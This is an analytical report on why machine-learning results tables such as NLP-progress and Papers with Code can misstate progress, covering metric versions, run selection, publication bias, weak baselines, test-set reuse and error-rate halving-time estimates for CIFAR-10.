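The six systems rank in the same order on both test sets, but the gaps between them differ. ELMo is 0.87 points behind Flair on the original test set and 0.47 behind on the corrected one, CoNLL++. In a single table, ELMo's corrected score of 93.42 would rank above Flair's original score of 93.09. NLP-progress avoided this by giving CoNLL++ a separate table.

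Entries also differ in how they use the development set, a part of the data that researchers normally use to choose settings. Some researchers add it to the training data before the final test, which gives the system more examples. NLP-progress marks five of its 27 CoNLL 2003 entries, including Flair's, with a diamond to show this. The corresponding ACL Wiki page, *CONLL-2003 (State of the art)*, lists the same Flair score without a note, under a heading that gives the training data as the training split alone.

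Listing scores from a development set, also called a validation set, as test scores can cause a more serious problem. Researchers choose the version of a system that does best on the validation set, so its score there tends to be too high. ImageNet is the most prominent case. Codesota's *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test* defines accuracy as the share of validation images that a model labels correctly, whereas the winners of the annual ImageNet contest earned their scores on a hidden test set. Codesota discloses the difference in its definition of the metric, but someone who copied only the numbers into a table of contest results would be mixing two different measurements.

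### BLEU and other metrics with several versions

BLEU compares a machine translation with one that a person wrote. The usual formula is

BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4),

where pₙ is the share of n-word sequences in the machine translation that also occur in the human one, and B lowers the score of translations that are too short. The result depends on tokenization, the rules for dividing a text into words. For example, suppose the human translation is "a rich-text editor" and the machine's is "a rich-text file". If "rich-text" is one word, two of the machine's three words are right, so p₁ is 67%. If it is two words, three of four are right and p₁ is 75%, although the translation hasn't changed.

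Post measured the effect on real translations. He scored one system's output from the 2017 WMT contest, in 12 translation directions, with different ways of preparing the text. The table shows four of the directions.

| Direction | Common tokenizer | Compound words split | Official WMT tokenization | Rare words masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 31.2 | 31.7 | 33.0 | 31.4 |
| English to German | 25.8 | 26.1 | 26.6 | 26.5 |
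| English to Russian | 33.3 | 33.3 | 32.0 | 33.8 |
| English to Finnish | 22.2 | 22.6 | 22.0 | 25.4 |

The first three methods differed by up to 1.8 points and by about 1.0 on average over all 12 directions. Post notes that many papers report improvements smaller than this. The last column simulates the mistake of replacing every rare word with the same placeholder. Two different rare words then count as a match, which raised the Finnish score by 3.2 points. Post had found a milder problem of this sort in his own work, where preparing the human translation incorrectly changed scores by half a point.

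Ignoring capital letters also raised the German-to-English score, from 31.2 to 32.5 with the common tokenizer. It reached 34.2 with the official tokenization, so the score for the same translations could vary by 3 points.

The entries on NLP-progress use different versions of BLEU or don't specify which one. For their French system, Edunov and colleagues report 45.6 with their own tokenization and 43.8 with sacreBLEU, Post's program for standardizing the calculation. The table gives only the higher score. It also lists a 2020 system called Admin at 43.8, so Edunov's system is either 1.8 points ahead or level with it, depending on how Admin's researchers calculated their score.

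Subtracting a fixed amount would not make the scores comparable, because the effect of tokenization varies. In Post's test, the official tokenization raised the German-to-English score and lowered the English-to-Russian one. *Addressing the Rare Word Problem in Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Sutskever and colleagues, 2014) gives both 37.0 and 35.8 for the best earlier English-to-French system, a difference of 1.2 points. On the 2015 French test set, Edunov and colleagues' system scored 43.95 with their tokenization and 40.91 with sacreBLEU, a difference of 3.0. The estimated benefit of back-translation also fell, from 4.0 points to 2.6.

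Other metrics have the same weakness, though usually to a lesser degree. In *If You Build Your Own NER Scorer, Non-replicable Results Will Come*, Lignos and Kamyab (2020) tried to replicate a published system for finding names and compared two scoring programs. The programs handle improper label sequences differently, such as when a word is marked as the continuation of a name that never began. On CoNLL 2003, this difference makes one program's F1 scores about 0.5 points higher, which would be enough to move Flair past four other entries in the NLP-progress table.

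### Metric names on Papers with Code

Free-text metric names soon multiplied on Papers with Code. *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues, 2020) examined the site's data as of June 2020, only half a year after the period this report covers. The data contained 32,209 results from 3,867 papers on 2,298 benchmark datasets.

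Contributors used 812 different metric names, including 63 for the F1 score. The researchers sorted the names by hand into 187 metrics, but could not assign 271 of them, such as "All" and "Test", to any metric. Some contributors entered the name of a dataset instead of a metric. Others used labels such as "Kitchen" and "Books", which made sense only to someone who had read the source paper.

Standardizing the names doesn't always make the scores comparable. "AUC" means the area under a curve, but researchers commonly use two different curves. ROUGE is a family of metrics for summaries, and many entries didn't specify which one. Researchers also use either of two formulas to average F1 over several classes, and the two rarely give the same result. In some cases Blagec and colleagues could not identify the metric even from the source paper.

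About 77% of the benchmarks had only one metric in their tables. Accuracy was the most common metric, used for 38% of the benchmarks. On a benchmark where 95% of the items belong to one class, a system that always predicts that class scores 95% accuracy without having learned anything useful. CIFAR-10 doesn't have this problem, because its ten classes are equal in size.

The figures describe what contributors entered, and the papers may have reported more metrics. This hardly matters for judging the tables, since readers see only the entered scores. But if the papers did report more, part of the problem arose when contributors copied the scores, and someone could fix that part by going back to the papers.

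### How far notes and links helped

The tables' maintainers could reply that they never asked readers to trust the scores blindly, as Benenson's warning in *Who is the best at X* shows. Most entries on the volunteer lists name or link to a paper, and many have notes, so readers can check the conditions behind the scores.

Separate tables and symbols beside entries work well against misleading comparisons when a paper states its conditions clearly and someone has read it. The separate table for CoNLL++ keeps readers from comparing scores on different test labels. On NLP-progress, diamonds mark systems that trained on the development set. An early copy of the site's page *Named entity recognition* lists a 2017 system by Peters and others at 91.93 without the diamond it has now. The translation page also has an asterisk for RNMT+, whose scores are averages over 21 consecutive evaluations.

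A missing note can mislead readers, as in the ACL Wiki's entry for Flair. Notes can also be lost when another site imports the scores, as Benenson's were.

Links are of limited help, because a reader who wanted to compare all the German entries on the translation page would have to open a dozen papers and look for the scoring method in each. Post looked for it in seven influential translation papers and could not determine the exact method in four of them. One of the four introduced the Transformer, whose score of 28.4 is on NLP-progress. In another paper, the researchers had split compound words before scoring but mentioned this only on their project's website.

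More columns would have solved only part of the problem. HyperAI's *Machine Translation On Wmt2014 English German*, which resembles a Papers with Code leaderboard, has columns for hardware burden and operations per network pass, but none for the version of BLEU. Volunteers could have filled in such a column for Edunov and colleagues' system, but not for the four papers whose methods Post could not determine.

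Differences in scoring are easiest to prevent before publication. Sotabench ran every model through the same evaluator, though only for eight benchmarks. SacreBLEU downloads the human translations itself, applies the official tokenization and prints a line of settings for researchers to include in their papers. Post modelled this approach on research in English parsing, the analysis of sentence structure, where researchers had long shared a scoring program called evalb. Its settings file specifies details such as whether punctuation counts, and he credits it with almost 30 years of comparable scores.

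## Which results reached the tables

Even a complete and accurate results table can mislead, because reported scores are not a random sample of the scores that systems obtain. Researchers choose which run to put in a paper. They and the reviewers decide whether the paper is published, and a volunteer decides whether to add its score to the table. The research community also decides which benchmarks are worth using.

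If a filter adds 0.3 points to every score in a record series (the best score to date plotted against time), the series is 0.3 points too high, but the improvement between any two years is correct. If it adds nothing in the early years and 0.5 points in the later ones, the slope is also wrong, and progress looks faster than it was.

### The run that researchers report

Suppose LarchNet's developers train the network ten times from different random starting values, and the accuracies follow a normal distribution with a mean of 92.8% and a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The chance that one run scores below x is Φ((x − 92.8)/0.2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance that all n runs score below x is that probability raised to the power n. This gives the distribution of the best score, and its mean is the expected best score.

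| Number of runs | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected gain if the standard deviation is 0.2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.50 |

The best of ten runs is therefore expected to reach about 93.1%, although the method has not improved. If the record is 93.0%, a single run has a 16% chance of beating it, and the best of ten has an 82% chance.

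The calculation assumes the developers choose the run by its test score. If they choose by the score on a separate validation set, the expected gain on the test set is 0.31 points times the correlation between the two scores across runs, or about 0.15 points if the correlation is 0.5. In the case of test-set selection that Benenson's contributors noted, the gain on CIFAR-10 was only 0.09 points.

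Choosing the best run always raises scores. If everyone reports the best of ten runs, the level of the record series changes but its slope does not. If researchers went from reporting a single run to reporting the best of a hundred over a decade, the series would rise by half a point from this alone. Cheaper computing makes extra runs easier, but larger networks make them more expensive, so the slope could become steeper or shallower.

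Published gains are often small enough for this to matter. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured how much scores vary on five tasks, including CIFAR-10, labelling image regions on PASCAL and two language benchmarks. They changed one source of randomness at a time and trained each system 200 times. Drawing a different sample of the data caused the most variance. Different starting values generally caused less than half as much, and repeating the search for good training settings caused about as much as different starting values. The scores were close to normally distributed, as the best-of-ten calculation assumes.

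The researchers then compared this variation with the improvements listed on Papers with Code. The average improvement was about two standard deviations (2σ). This is slightly below the difference of 1.645 × √2 × σ, or about 2.3σ, that a one-sided test at the 5% level requires when each of two systems has a single score. Some improvements were well above this threshold and others well below it. The test is somewhat too strict for a leaderboard, however, because all the systems are scored on the same test items and so share some of the random variation.

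Bouthillier and colleagues also simulated comparisons between single runs. These produced a false winner about 10% of the time when two methods were equally good, and failed to detect the better method about 75% of the time when one was meaningfully better. Single scores are so unreliable that they are a poor way to pick the better of two neighbouring entries, even when nobody has chosen the runs for their scores.

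### The decision to publish

If all ten of LarchNet's runs had ended below the record, its developers would have had less reason to write a paper. Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, observe that language researchers publish few experiments that fail to improve results on the standard test set. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) points out that authors hold back negative results and journals reject them. It is hard to tell who is responsible, because authors may be anticipating what editors want.

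No figure covers machine learning as a whole, but there are some for narrower fields. According to *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026), McGreivy and Hakim reviewed 82 articles that used machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. In 93% of them, the authors claimed to outperform standard numerical methods, and 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines. In psychology, 96% of ordinary papers had positive results, compared with 44% of Registered Reports, which journals agree to publish whatever the outcome. The two kinds of paper may have tested different sorts of hypotheses, so publication bias may not explain the whole gap.

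Unpublished failures make the average published method look better than the average method tried. They have less effect on a record series, because a score below the record would not have changed it. But luck can inflate the record. Suppose 20 teams develop methods exactly as good as the current best, and each trains its system once, with scores again having a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The highest of the 20 scores will be about 0.37 points above the average, and the team that gets it is the most likely to publish. With 100 teams, the highest score will be about 0.50 points above the average.

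This kind of luck makes the slope slightly too steep, mainly on benchmarks where real progress has nearly stopped. It can't account for large improvements, such as the 7.5-point gap on Benenson's page between the best CIFAR-10 accuracy and that of the famous 2012 network.

Reviewers who ask only whether a method beats its baseline can also accept a long run of papers that together bring no overall improvement. Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009) found this in information retrieval, the study of search engines, in *Improvements that don't add up*. They checked every paper at one leading conference from 1998 to 2008 and at another from 2004 to 2008 for results on the test collections of TREC, an evaluation programme in which many groups run their search systems on the same documents and queries. *Relative Significance is Insufficient* (Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues), a shorter account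 of the survey, reports 108 papers, which used 83 different test collections derived from 11 original ones.

The main metric was mean average precision, which is higher when a system puts relevant documents near the top of its results. Many papers reported improvements, often statistically significant ones, but scores on the standard search tasks showed no upward trend over the decade. The baselines were often worse than the median system in the original TREC evaluation, and only three papers reported any result above the best one from that evaluation. Terrier, a free search system released in 2005, scored 0.248 on one collection, which was better than all but four of the results published after its release.

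This doesn't prove that the whole field stood still. The researchers acknowledge that the best of the many original TREC systems was a demanding standard, because luck probably raised its score a little. Scores also improved on one newer task, finding the key web pages on a topic.

Weak baselines exaggerate the gains that papers claim, but they distort the volunteer tables less, because the tables list the scores themselves. For the search tasks in the survey, a series of record scores would have been nearly flat, whereas a count of the papers reporting improvements would have suggested steady progress. Armstrong and colleagues built a public database of results, evaluatIR.org, so that reviewers could compare scores across papers.

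### Old methods under equal conditions

The method named in a table row may not be the reason its score beat the previous record. Researchers usually spend more effort tuning their own system than the one they compare it with. Two groups measured the effect of this difference by retraining old and new methods with equal care.

In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) compared three language model designs: the LSTM (1997), the recurrent highway network (2016) and the NAS cell (2016), which a program had designed. They gave each design the same number of adjustable parameters and ran thousands of trials with an automatic tuner to find good training settings. The table gives perplexities on the Penn Treebank, where lower is better, for models with 24 or 25 million parameters.

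| Design | Earlier published result | After equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 78.4 (2014) | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 (2016) | 62.2 |
| NAS cell | 64.0 (2016) | 59.7 |

The LSTM, the oldest design, went from last place to first. It also had the best score on WikiText-2, with 65.9 against 69.8 for the NAS cell and 75.6 for the highway network. On a third benchmark, where models predict individual characters, the LSTM and the highway network were about level, and neither matched the best published score. Melis and colleagues attribute the shortfall to training their models for only about a tenth as long.

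Besides being better tuned, the new LSTM differed from the 2014 one in using two recent techniques. It used one set of word representations for both input and output, and an improved form of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. It scored 63.2 without the shared representations and 64.5 without the improved dropout. The fall in perplexity between 2014 and 2017 was therefore real progress, but much of it came from better training and only a little from new designs. The level and slope of the record series are correct as a history of what people achieved, but misleading as a history of the designs in the method column.

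Melis and colleagues also retrained their best models with different starting values. On the Penn Treebank the scores varied by roughly 0.4, and they concluded that only a gap of about 1.0 was reliable. Four entries in the NLP-progress table lie between 54.19 and 54.52, so their order may be due to chance, although the margin is only a rough guide for these different models. The tuner's choices also partly reflected luck, since on the validation set the models it picked were about one standard deviation better than the average of their reruns.

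In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) found a worse case in metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together so that a program can find more pictures of the same bird or car. Most metric learning papers propose new losses, the formulas that training tries to minimize. Many reported more than twice the accuracy of the contrastive loss from 2006.

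The researchers tested that loss and 13 other methods, the newest from 2019, under the same conditions:

1. Every method started from the same network, already trained on ImageNet, and used the same image augmentation.
2. An automatic search tried 50 combinations of settings for each loss and judged them only on parts of the training data.
3. The researchers trained each method ten times with the best settings and averaged the test results.

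The table shows how often the image that a system ranked as most similar was of the right class.

| Dataset | Before metric learning | Contrastive loss (2006) | Best newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB200 (birds) | 51.1% | 68.1% | 67.7% (2019) |
| Cars196 | 46.9% | 81.8% | 85.5% (2018) |
| Stanford Online Products | 50.7% | 73.1% | 76.2% (2019) |

Thirteen years of new loss functions raised scores by between zero and four points. Much of the apparent progress came from weak baselines. Musgrave and colleagues trace some of the low scores for the old losses to a 2016 paper whose implementation used only a small part of the information in each batch of images. Later researchers cited those scores instead of testing the old losses again.

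The newer papers had also changed the starting network. On CUB200, one common network scored 41.1% before any metric learning and another scored 51.1%, a bigger difference than between any two of the losses. Most papers also had no validation set and reported the highest test accuracy from regular checks during training, which amounts to choosing the best of many runs by test score.

A volunteer who copied the results of all these papers correctly would have produced a table of steeply rising records. Part of the rise would have come from stronger networks, which are a kind of progress, but part would have come only from using the test set for selection. Readers could not separate the two effects unless the table had columns for the network and the selection method.

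### The volunteer's decision

Anyone could add a result to Papers with Code if it was publicly available as a preprint, conference paper or journal article, according to *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021). Results did not have to be peer reviewed, so the site could include some that reviewers would have rejected.

Contributors probably favoured high scores. Authors who entered their own results had more reason to add a record score than a mediocre one, and volunteers often kept only a paper's best score. The average entry was therefore probably better than the average published result.

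Leaving out a score can only make a table's record scores look worse or make an improvement appear later than it happened. The Penn Treebank table on NLP-progress, for example, omits the large pretrained models of 2019, so it doesn't show a drop of more than 13 points in perplexity, far more than lucky runs could produce. Whether this omission is a bias depends on the table's purpose.

It is unknown how the volunteers' choices affected the slope. Koch and colleagues found that Papers with Code had little from before 2015. If early records are missing, a series starts too low and rises too steeply. If recent results are entered late, it ends too low and rises too slowly until they are added.

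### The choice of benchmark

LarchNet's developers would very likely have tested it on a well-known dataset, because that would let them compare their result with many others and make it easier to convince reviewers. Koch and colleagues studied how far this habit concentrates research, using the data on Papers with Code as of June 2021. Their main analysis covered 26,691 papers, 2,063 datasets and 133 broad tasks.

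They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. If xᵢ is the number of times that papers on a task used dataset i, n is the number of datasets and x̄ is the average use, then

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄).

The researchers multiplied G by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples. The corrected value is 0 if papers use all datasets equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. Suppose papers use one dataset 70 times and three others ten times each. The sum of the differences is 360 and the denominator is 800, so G is 0.45, or 0.60 after the correction.

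The median for real tasks in 2020 was also 0.60. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. The increase was smaller for language tasks, and its size there depended on the statistical model. Across the site, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses. Papers with Code linked papers to datasets partly by searching for names, so some of the recorded uses were wrong. The researchers removed the least plausible ones, and the trend remained under other reasonable analysis choices.

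Many of the popular datasets came from other tasks. In more than half of the computer vision communities, borrowed datasets accounted for at least 71.9% of dataset use. Only 7.49% of the papers on image generation used a dataset made for that task. A rising score on a borrowed benchmark may be weaker evidence of progress on the task.

The concentration of results on popular benchmarks most likely makes progress look faster than it was across all tasks. A popular benchmark attracts more attempts, so its record falls more often, and researchers develop methods to suit it. Neglected tasks have few entries and add little to any average. The rate of progress shown for a popular benchmark can still be correct for that benchmark, and a long series of comparable scores exists only because so many people used the same data. Nobody can calculate the size of the bias from the tables, because they contain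 no scores for the benchmarks that researchers ignored.

### Repeated use of one test set

When thousands of researchers use the same test images, their methods may gradually become fitted to those images, even if nobody cheats. Researchers build on the ideas that scored well and drop the rest, so information about the test set influences later designs.

*The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) cites a deliberate attack in which a person sees each model's score before designing the next. After i models on a test set of N items, the attack can in theory inflate accuracy by roughly √(i/N). For 100 models and CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, that is 0.1, or ten percentage points. Ordinary researchers don't carry out such attacks, so experiments have to show how much inflation occurs in practice.

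On Kaggle, a website for data analysis competitions, entrants see their scores on one test set during the contest, and the organizers use another to decide the winner. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) reports that the two scores often differed significantly. But a later study of about a hundred Kaggle competitions, described in *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), found little evidence that the scores shown during contests were substantially inflated. The later study is stronger evidence because it was systematic and the two test sets in each competition came from the same source.

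In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested the charge on two of the most heavily used benchmarks. They made new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, using the original image sources and labelling instructions. Then they ran a wide range of older and newer models on the original and new test sets.

| Benchmark | Model | Original images | New images | Drop in points |
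|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 layers | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | ResNet, 152 layers | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The ranking hardly changed, however. If years of reuse had inflated the scores more and more, the newest models should have lost the most, but they lost the least. A straight line fits the CIFAR-10 results well:

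new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7.

An improvement from 90% to 95% on the original images therefore corresponds to one from about 79% to 88% on the new images. For ImageNet, the multiplier is 1.11.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably harder. To check how much image selection mattered, they made three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of photographs. The sets differed in how often paid workers had agreed that a picture matched its label. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on one set, 3.2 points lower on another and 2.1 points higher on the set with the most agreement. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) also attributes most of the drop to differences between the images, although it describes tuning on test sets as common.

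Test-set reuse could still have raised all the scores by a similar amount. Recht and colleagues say their experiment can't rule this out, because the new images did not come from exactly the same distribution as the old ones. Such a bias would raise the level of a record series without changing its slope.

The multipliers above 1 also depend on the choice of scale. From random features to PyramidNet, accuracy rose by 12.8 points on the original CIFAR-10 images and by 22.4 on the new ones, so progress looks faster on the new set. But the error rate fell by a factor of nine on the original images, from 14.4% to 1.6%, and by a factor of six on the new ones, from 26.9% to 4.5%. Both patterns could arise because the new images are harder, without any fitting to the test set. The original scores don't necessarily understate progress when it is measured by the ratio of error rates.

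Having many classes may give image benchmarks some protection against overfitting when a test set is reused. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) gives this as one reason why ImageNet has held up after hundreds of published results on the same 50,000 images. The same may therefore not be true of tasks with only two possible answers.

For language tasks, the closest test is Gorman and Bedrick's study of part-of-speech tagging. From the ACL Wiki's state-of-the-art page, they selected nine taggers with available software and data, and got six to run. On the standard test sections of the *Wall Street Journal* collection, the taggers' accuracies were close to the published ones and their ranking was the same. Gorman and Bedrick then split the collection at random 20 times and trained and tested all six taggers on each split. They did the same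 with OntoNotes, which contains much of the same text with new labels. The table shows in how many of the 20 splits the newer tagger was significantly better.

| Older and newer tagger | *Wall Street Journal* | OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|
| TnT (2000) and Collins (2002) | 20 | 20 |
| Collins (2002) and LAPOS (2011) | 20 | 7 |
| LAPOS (2011) and Stanford (2011) | 1 | 0 |
| Stanford (2011) and NLP4J (2016) | 19 | 20 |
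| NLP4J (2016) and Flair (2018) | 20 | 20 |

These results are nearly the reverse of those for images. The taggers scored slightly higher on the random splits, but one step in their ranking did not always hold. The Stanford tagger was less accurate than LAPOS on two of the random splits of the *Wall Street Journal* text and on 14 of the OntoNotes splits.

Gorman and Bedrick describe the Stanford tagger's lead as overfitted to the standard test sections. The *Wall Street Journal* results also fit a simpler explanation, that the lead is real but too small to detect reliably. Stanford was behind in only two of the 20 divisions, and the researchers used a strict test because they made many comparisons. The OntoNotes results are harder to explain this way, though the new labels and the smaller selection of text may have favoured LAPOS.

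The higher scores on random divisions don't rule out inflation on the standard sections. Random divisions are easier because they can put sentences from the same article into both the training and the test data. In the standard division, for example, "asbestos" occurs 15 times in a single training article and once in the test set. Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, argue that both kinds of division overestimate how well systems perform on new text. Szymański and Gorman (2020) suggest estimating how likely one tagger is to beat another across several datasets, while allowing for the conclusion that the two are practically equal.

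The Stanford tagger's doubtful lead over LAPOS hardly affects the series of records. In Gorman and Bedrick's runs on the standard sections, accuracy rose by 1.28 points between TnT in 2000 and Flair in 2018, and that lead accounted for 0.13 points of the rise.

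## Whether the tables can support long-run trend estimates

Anyone can calculate from Benenson's published table that the error rate of the best CIFAR-10 system halved about every 19 months between 2011 and 2015. But a different starting year, a gap in a later table or a rule about training data can change the estimate to anywhere between 14 and 32 months, and leaving in a single row that should be deleted changes it to five years.

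### From a table to a record series

Six steps turn a results table into an estimate of the rate of progress:

1. Choose which rows to use, for example by dropping human scores and results with extra training data.
2. Give each remaining entry a date.
3. Sort the entries by date.
4. Go through them in order and keep an entry only if it beats every earlier one.
5. Choose a scale for the scores.
6. Fit a curve and read off the rate.

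A program can do most of the work of importing the tables, but someone has to check what it leaves out. When Eckersley and Nasser imported Benenson's tables to draw their progress graphs, the program logged that it was skipping a score of 40.6 points, the only result under Benenson's heading for the 2011 PASCAL detection contest.

The choice of scale matters most for high scores. A rise from 90% to 95% accuracy is twice as many points as a rise from 95% to 97.5%, but both halve the error rate, first from 10% to 5% and then to 2.5%. Accuracy can't go above 100%, so gains in points have to shrink eventually, even if the error rate keeps halving at regular intervals. On a graph with a logarithmic scale for the error rate, this steady halving appears as a straight line.

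Published charts often use plain accuracy, as Our World in Data (2024) does in its long-run ImageNet chart, built from Papers with Code data.

### CIFAR-10 on Benenson's page

*Classification datasets results* has 48 machine results for CIFAR-10. It dates them only by year, so the series can have at most one point per year. Neither of the 2016 entries set a record.

| Year | Best accuracy | Error | Gain in points | Share of error removed | Method |
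|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 80% | 20% | – | – | Hierarchical kernel descriptors |
| 2012 | 90.5% | 9.5% | 10.5 | 53% | Network with automatically tuned settings |
| 2013 | 90.68% | 9.32% | 0.18 | 2% | DropConnect |
| 2014 | 93.72% | 6.28% | 3.04 | 33% | Spatially sparse network |
| 2015 | 96.53% | 3.47% | 2.81 | 45% | Fractional max-pooling |

If the error falls from e₁ to e₂ in T years, then

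halving time = T / log₂(e₁/e₂).

From 2011 to 2015 the error fell by a factor of 5.76, which is 2.53 halvings in four years, or one every 19 months. This estimate uses only the first and last points. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of all five errors gives one halving every 21 months.

A straight line fitted to the accuracies rises by 3.6 percentage points a year and gives an impossible 101% for 2016. Whether progress was speeding up also depends on the scale, because the gain in 2015 was slightly smaller than the gain in 2014 in percentage points but clearly larger as a share of the remaining error.

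The starting year affects the estimate more than the fitting method does. More than half of the error disappeared in 2012, so a series that begins that year has a halving time of 25 months instead of 19. Part of the 2012 jump came from data augmentation. According to notes preserved in a repost of *Classification datasets results*, that year's record system scored 85.02% without it.

The notes are complete enough to build a rough series of results without data augmentation. Accuracy in this series rises from 85.02% in 2012 to 93.45% in 2015, so the error rate halves every 30 months. The true halving time could be longer, because another 2012 paper has an ambiguous note, "87% error on the unaugmented data", which must mean accuracy. Starting from 87% would give a halving time of 36 months.

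Dates add more uncertainty, because an entry for 2011 and one for 2015 could be anywhere from just over three to almost five years apart. The same two scores therefore fit any halving time from 14 to 24 months.

Dating results by preprint instead of conference can also change the shape of the curve. The all-convolutional network that scored 95.59% appears on Benenson's page under ICLR 2015, but the preprint dates from 21 December 2014. If its first version already contained that score, researchers removed 53% of the remaining error in 2014 and 21% in 2015, so progress seems to slow at the end of the series instead of speeding up.

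Leaving in the human estimate of 94% would be the most damaging mistake. The page lists it under 2011 like any other result, and no machine result on the page exceeded it until 2015. The record series would therefore have only two points, 94% and 96.53%, and the halving time for the error rate would be 61 months.

### A later table with missing records

Codesota's *CIFAR-10* lists nine results, three of which set records: 93.57% in December 2015, 99.37% in December 2019 and 99.50% in October 2020. The series therefore gives no rate of improvement for 2011 to 2015. It also starts too low, because the 93.57% is the residual network's result, which ranked only seventh among the machine results on Benenson's page.

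The missing records make later progress look faster. Between 2015 and 2019, Codesota's error falls from 6.43% to 0.63%, halving every 14 months. Starting from Benenson's 3.47% instead gives a halving time of about 20 months over the same four years. The difference comes entirely from which 2015 result the table contains, not from any miscopied score.

Missing records distort a trend estimate most when they fall at either end of the series. If Benenson's page lacked fractional max-pooling, its 2015 record would be 95.59% and the error halving time from 2011 would be 22 months instead of 19. Omitting the 2013 record would not change this estimate, which uses only the first and last points.

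Some of the missing results are in other tables for the same images. Papers With Code 2's *AutoML on CIFAR-10 Image Classification* is a leaderboard for networks designed by programs. It lists an error rate of 1.93% from August 2018, which would be a record in Codesota's series. The leaderboard ranks systems by error instead of accuracy, so anyone merging the tables would have to convert the scores.

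HyperAI's *Image Classification On Cifar 10* appears to be a copy of the main Papers with Code table and is much fuller. An unsorted version of HyperAI's table still includes the famous 2012 network at 89%. But neither version shows dates, so a researcher would have to look up each paper's date before building a time series.

Even a complete table would mix systems trained on different data. Big Transfer, which reached the 99.37% accuracy in 2019, was pretrained on a large collection of other images before it was trained on CIFAR-10. Of the models Recht and colleagues tested that were trained only on CIFAR-10, the best was a 2018 network with an error of 1.6%. If that was about the record for such models, their lowest error halved every 32 months after 2015.

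| Years | Results used | Error at start and end | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–2015 | Benenson's machine results | 20% to 3.47% | 19 months |
| 2011–2015 | The same, with the human estimate left in | 6% to 3.47% | 61 months |
| 2012–2015 | Benenson's machine results | 9.5% to 3.47% | 25 months |
| 2012–2015 | Results noted as having no augmentation | 14.98% to 6.55% | 30 months |
| 2015–2019 | Codesota's records | 6.43% to 0.63% | 14 months |
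| 2015–2019 | Benenson's record, then Codesota's | 3.47% to 0.63% | 20 months |
| 2015–2018 | Systems trained only on CIFAR-10 | 3.47% to 1.6% | 32 months |

The 20-month figure measures how quickly the best available system improved, whatever data it was trained on, while the 32-month figure measures how quickly researchers improved at learning from the same 50,000 images. The line fitted to Benenson's five error rates would have predicted 0.79% for 2019, close to the actual 0.63%, but only a system trained with outside data kept up with that line.

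### Wrong labels near the ceiling

Some test images may have the wrong label, so a perfect system could score below 100%. Ott and colleagues give this as a reason a benchmark's real ceiling is hard to determine. The effect on a halving time is easy to calculate by subtracting an assumed share of wrong labels from the error at the start and end of the trend, as in the table.

| Assumed share of wrong labels | Halving time, 2011–2015 | Halving time, 2015–2019 |
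|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19 months | 20 months |
| 0.3% | 18 months | 15 months |
| 0.5% | 18 months | 11 months |

If half a percent of the labels are wrong, they have little effect on an error rate of 20% but would account for most of an error rate of 0.63%. This calculation assumes that systems always give the true answer on mislabelled images. But a system may repeat the labellers' mistakes, especially if the training labels contain similar ones, and its score can then exceed the supposed ceiling.

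The seven highest scores in HyperAI's table lie between 99.37% and 99.5%, a range of 13 images, and leave little room for improvement. A trend fitted to such scores depends on a few doubtful images, so ending the series before scores get this high is safer.

### Studies of many benchmarks

Researchers who used the tables on a larger scale mostly avoided estimating one overall rate of progress. *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues, 2021) studied who sets records. It linked about 2,000 entries from 25 popular benchmarks on Papers with Code to the papers behind them, then grouped researchers and institutions into communities based on joint authorship and other connections.

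Communities that included several institutions and different types of organisation, and that kept working on a benchmark, were more likely to improve the record. The 25 benchmarks had about 80 entries each, far more than a typical Papers with Code table, and the researchers warn that their results don't extend beyond this selection. The European Commission (2021), whose research centre took part in the study, describes a boom in benchmarking since 2016. More attempts per year could make records fall faster even if the average attempt did not improve.

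The study by Ott and colleagues covers far more benchmarks. It relies on a database that Blagec, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues built from Papers with Code and described in *A curated, ontology-based, large-scale knowledge graph of artificial intelligence tasks and benchmarks* (2022). A knowledge graph stores facts as links between items, such as a model, a dataset and a score. Two experts spent several months sorting tasks into a hierarchy and merging different names for the same metric. The published version has 26,495 results on 3,633 benchmark datasets, taken from 7,649 papers dated from 2000 to August 2021.

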